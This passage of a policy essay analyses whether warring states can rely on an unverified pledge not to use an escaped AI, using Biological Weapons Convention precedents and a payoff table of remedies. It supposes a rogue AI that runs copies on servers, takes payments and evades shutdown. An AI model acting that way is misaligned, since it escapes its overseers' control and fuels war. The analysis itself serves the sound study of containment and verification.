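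The longest real dispute of this kind concerns the Biological Weapons Convention. Rosenberg writes in *Allergic Reaction* that the treaty contained no measures for verification or compliance. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol meant to add them. Guy Roberts (2003) defended that decision in *Arms Control without Arms Control*. Roberts argued that finding dangerous organisms proves little because they occur in soil and air, and that a violation is almost impossible to prove without a finished weapon or clear evidence of intent. Inspections would therefore miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest countries' defensive research. *Another Bad Treaty* (2001) argued that inspections would also burden companies in honest nations with bureaucracy and expose them to industrial espionage.

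The sceptics' best evidence is the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty and then built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. But the United States, which kept to the treaty, gave up nothing it still wanted by signing. Rosenberg notes that President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons three years earlier, in 1969. Red would be giving up help that might win the war, so the sceptics' case is stronger for this pledge than it was for that treaty.

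Iraq is weaker evidence against inspection than the sceptics thought, because intrusive inspection seems to have worked there. *Another Bad Treaty* argued that far more intrusive restrictions had failed to stop Saddam Hussein. But after the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new biological weapons programme after 1996.

Others believe that governments often keep promises that nobody can enforce. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* observes that most states comply with most of their agreements most of the time, without any world police force, and gives national honour as one reason. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the best-known statement of this view, argues that it is reasonable to assume states tend to comply, and that many violations don't result from a calculated decision to cheat. Critics reply that states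 mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. The pledge requires a great deal, so the general record of compliance probably makes it look safer than it is.

A pledge without outside checks could still work in four more specific ways.

Domestic law is one deterrent when verification is weak. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that even the American officials who rejected the convention's verification protocol proposed making it a crime to acquire or possess biological weapons. If Blue's parliament made it a crime to deal with the escaped AI, a colonel tempted to use it would have to fear his own country's police. The law would do much less to stop a cabinet that controls the prosecutors. It would probably work best between factions inside one state with independent courts, since a judge could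 order a search.

The pledge could also give insiders a reason to refuse to take part in a violation or to disclose it. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international work on slowing automated AI development. Their appeal shows that people who build AI will speak out about its dangers, but it was public, lawful and made in peacetime. The Soviet case is closer to Blue's, and it is less encouraging because 17 years passed between the signing of the treaty and the defection that revealed the programme's size.

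Hiding a capability makes it less useful, even if nobody is looking very hard. A state with a secret weapon can't threaten anyone with it, and can't easily test it or train troops to use it. Britain lost some of the value of Ultra by keeping it secret. A pledge therefore reduces G for help or payments that are hard to hide, such as an AI that directs thousands of drones or a payment in the form of a large server farm. It barely reduces G for advice on when to attack.

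Finally, each government may fear the AI enough to refuse it for its own sake. If Red's ministers expected to eventually lose more than 15 from the AI's help, instead of 12, they would refuse it even if they were certain that Blue had accepted, because they would lose more by joining in than the 30 they would lose by staying out. The pledge would then need no verification. AI Frontiers argues that many dangers of advanced AI, including rogue agents, threaten both the United States and China whichever of them builds it, which gives both a selfish reason for restraint.

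The evidence that leaders are this afraid is thin. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but people can think that and still want their army to use every advantage in a war. Senior American defence and intelligence officials have so far sounded more worried about falling behind.

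Guy Roberts concedes that the norm against biological weapons remains strong despite the lack of verification, since no country admits to having them. But a norm can make governments hide what they do without making them stop. Secret violations are the main danger for this pledge, so a norm of that kind would offer only modest reassurance.

An unchecked pledge could discourage large and visible breaches, and it gives honest officials a rule to appeal to. Whether it stops leaders from secretly taking advice from the AI depends almost entirely on how much they fear the AI. Red should sign such a pledge only if Red would be reasonably safe even if Blue cheated.

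### Changing the incentives

Red and Blue can try to change the numbers in the two formulas. The table starts from the earlier example, with G at 10, L at 20, d at 50%, S at 30 and M at 15. A government should keep the pledge as long as its estimate of the chance that the rival is cheating is no higher than the figure in the last column. The size of each change is a guess, made to compare the remedies.

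| Remedy | Assumed change | Detection probability needed | Highest tolerable suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33% | 25% |
| Better defence on both sides | G falls to 6, S to 20 | 23% | 58% |
| Heavier penalty | L rises to 40 | 20% | 50% |
| More openness or faster detection | d rises to 70% | 33% | 42% |
| Joint watch on the AI | G falls to 8, d rises to 60% | 29% | 37% |
| Better defence and heavier penalty | G falls to 6, S to 20, L rises to 40 | 13% | 77% |

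Better defence works well because it reduces both the temptation to cheat and the fear of being the only honest side. If Red often moves its depots and changes its ciphers, Blue gains less from the AI, and Red loses less if Blue cheats. However, an AI much better than human planners might find a way around each new precaution, and then G would not stay low.

A heavier penalty needs other governments' help, since Red and Blue are already at war and Red has little left to threaten. Brad Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping persuade North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring China into an agreement to slow AI development.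 Such a threat might also help enforce one. Doubling the penalty also doubles what an honest government loses in a false alarm, so a heavier penalty should require a higher standard of proof.

Openness can raise d and reassure an honest rival. AI Frontiers proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs and code. It argues that this would do the companies little harm, because rival states can already steal most of their secrets. That may be true, but Blue's headquarters has far more to lose than a company does, and Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that the risk could outweigh the benefit of a deal. Blue could more safely let inspectors into the companies that supply its approved models, although Red would learn nothing about a hidden server that way.

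Faster detection has the same effect on d and requires less access. With four months before an offensive, Red needs about a 16% chance of finding proof each month to reach a detection probability of 50%, and about 26% to reach 70%. Red could speed up detection by paying informants for prompt reports.

Red and Blue could also watch the escaped AI together instead of watching each other. They could share the addresses of servers where they find copies of it, ask companies in neutral countries to close its accounts, and trace its payments. None of this would require either army to reveal its plans. Shutting down copies would make the AI less useful to any client, and a server's records might show who had been using it.

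Daley discusses a related bargain, in which the United States and China warn each other about large training runs without limiting them. He considers this weaker than a cap but still useful, as long as neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A shared watch has a similar condition, because a government that expects the AI to win the war for it has no reason to help find it. Blue could join the search to learn where Red is looking, then warn the AI to move. Red should therefore keep some of its sources secret and not treat Blue's cooperation as proof of honesty.
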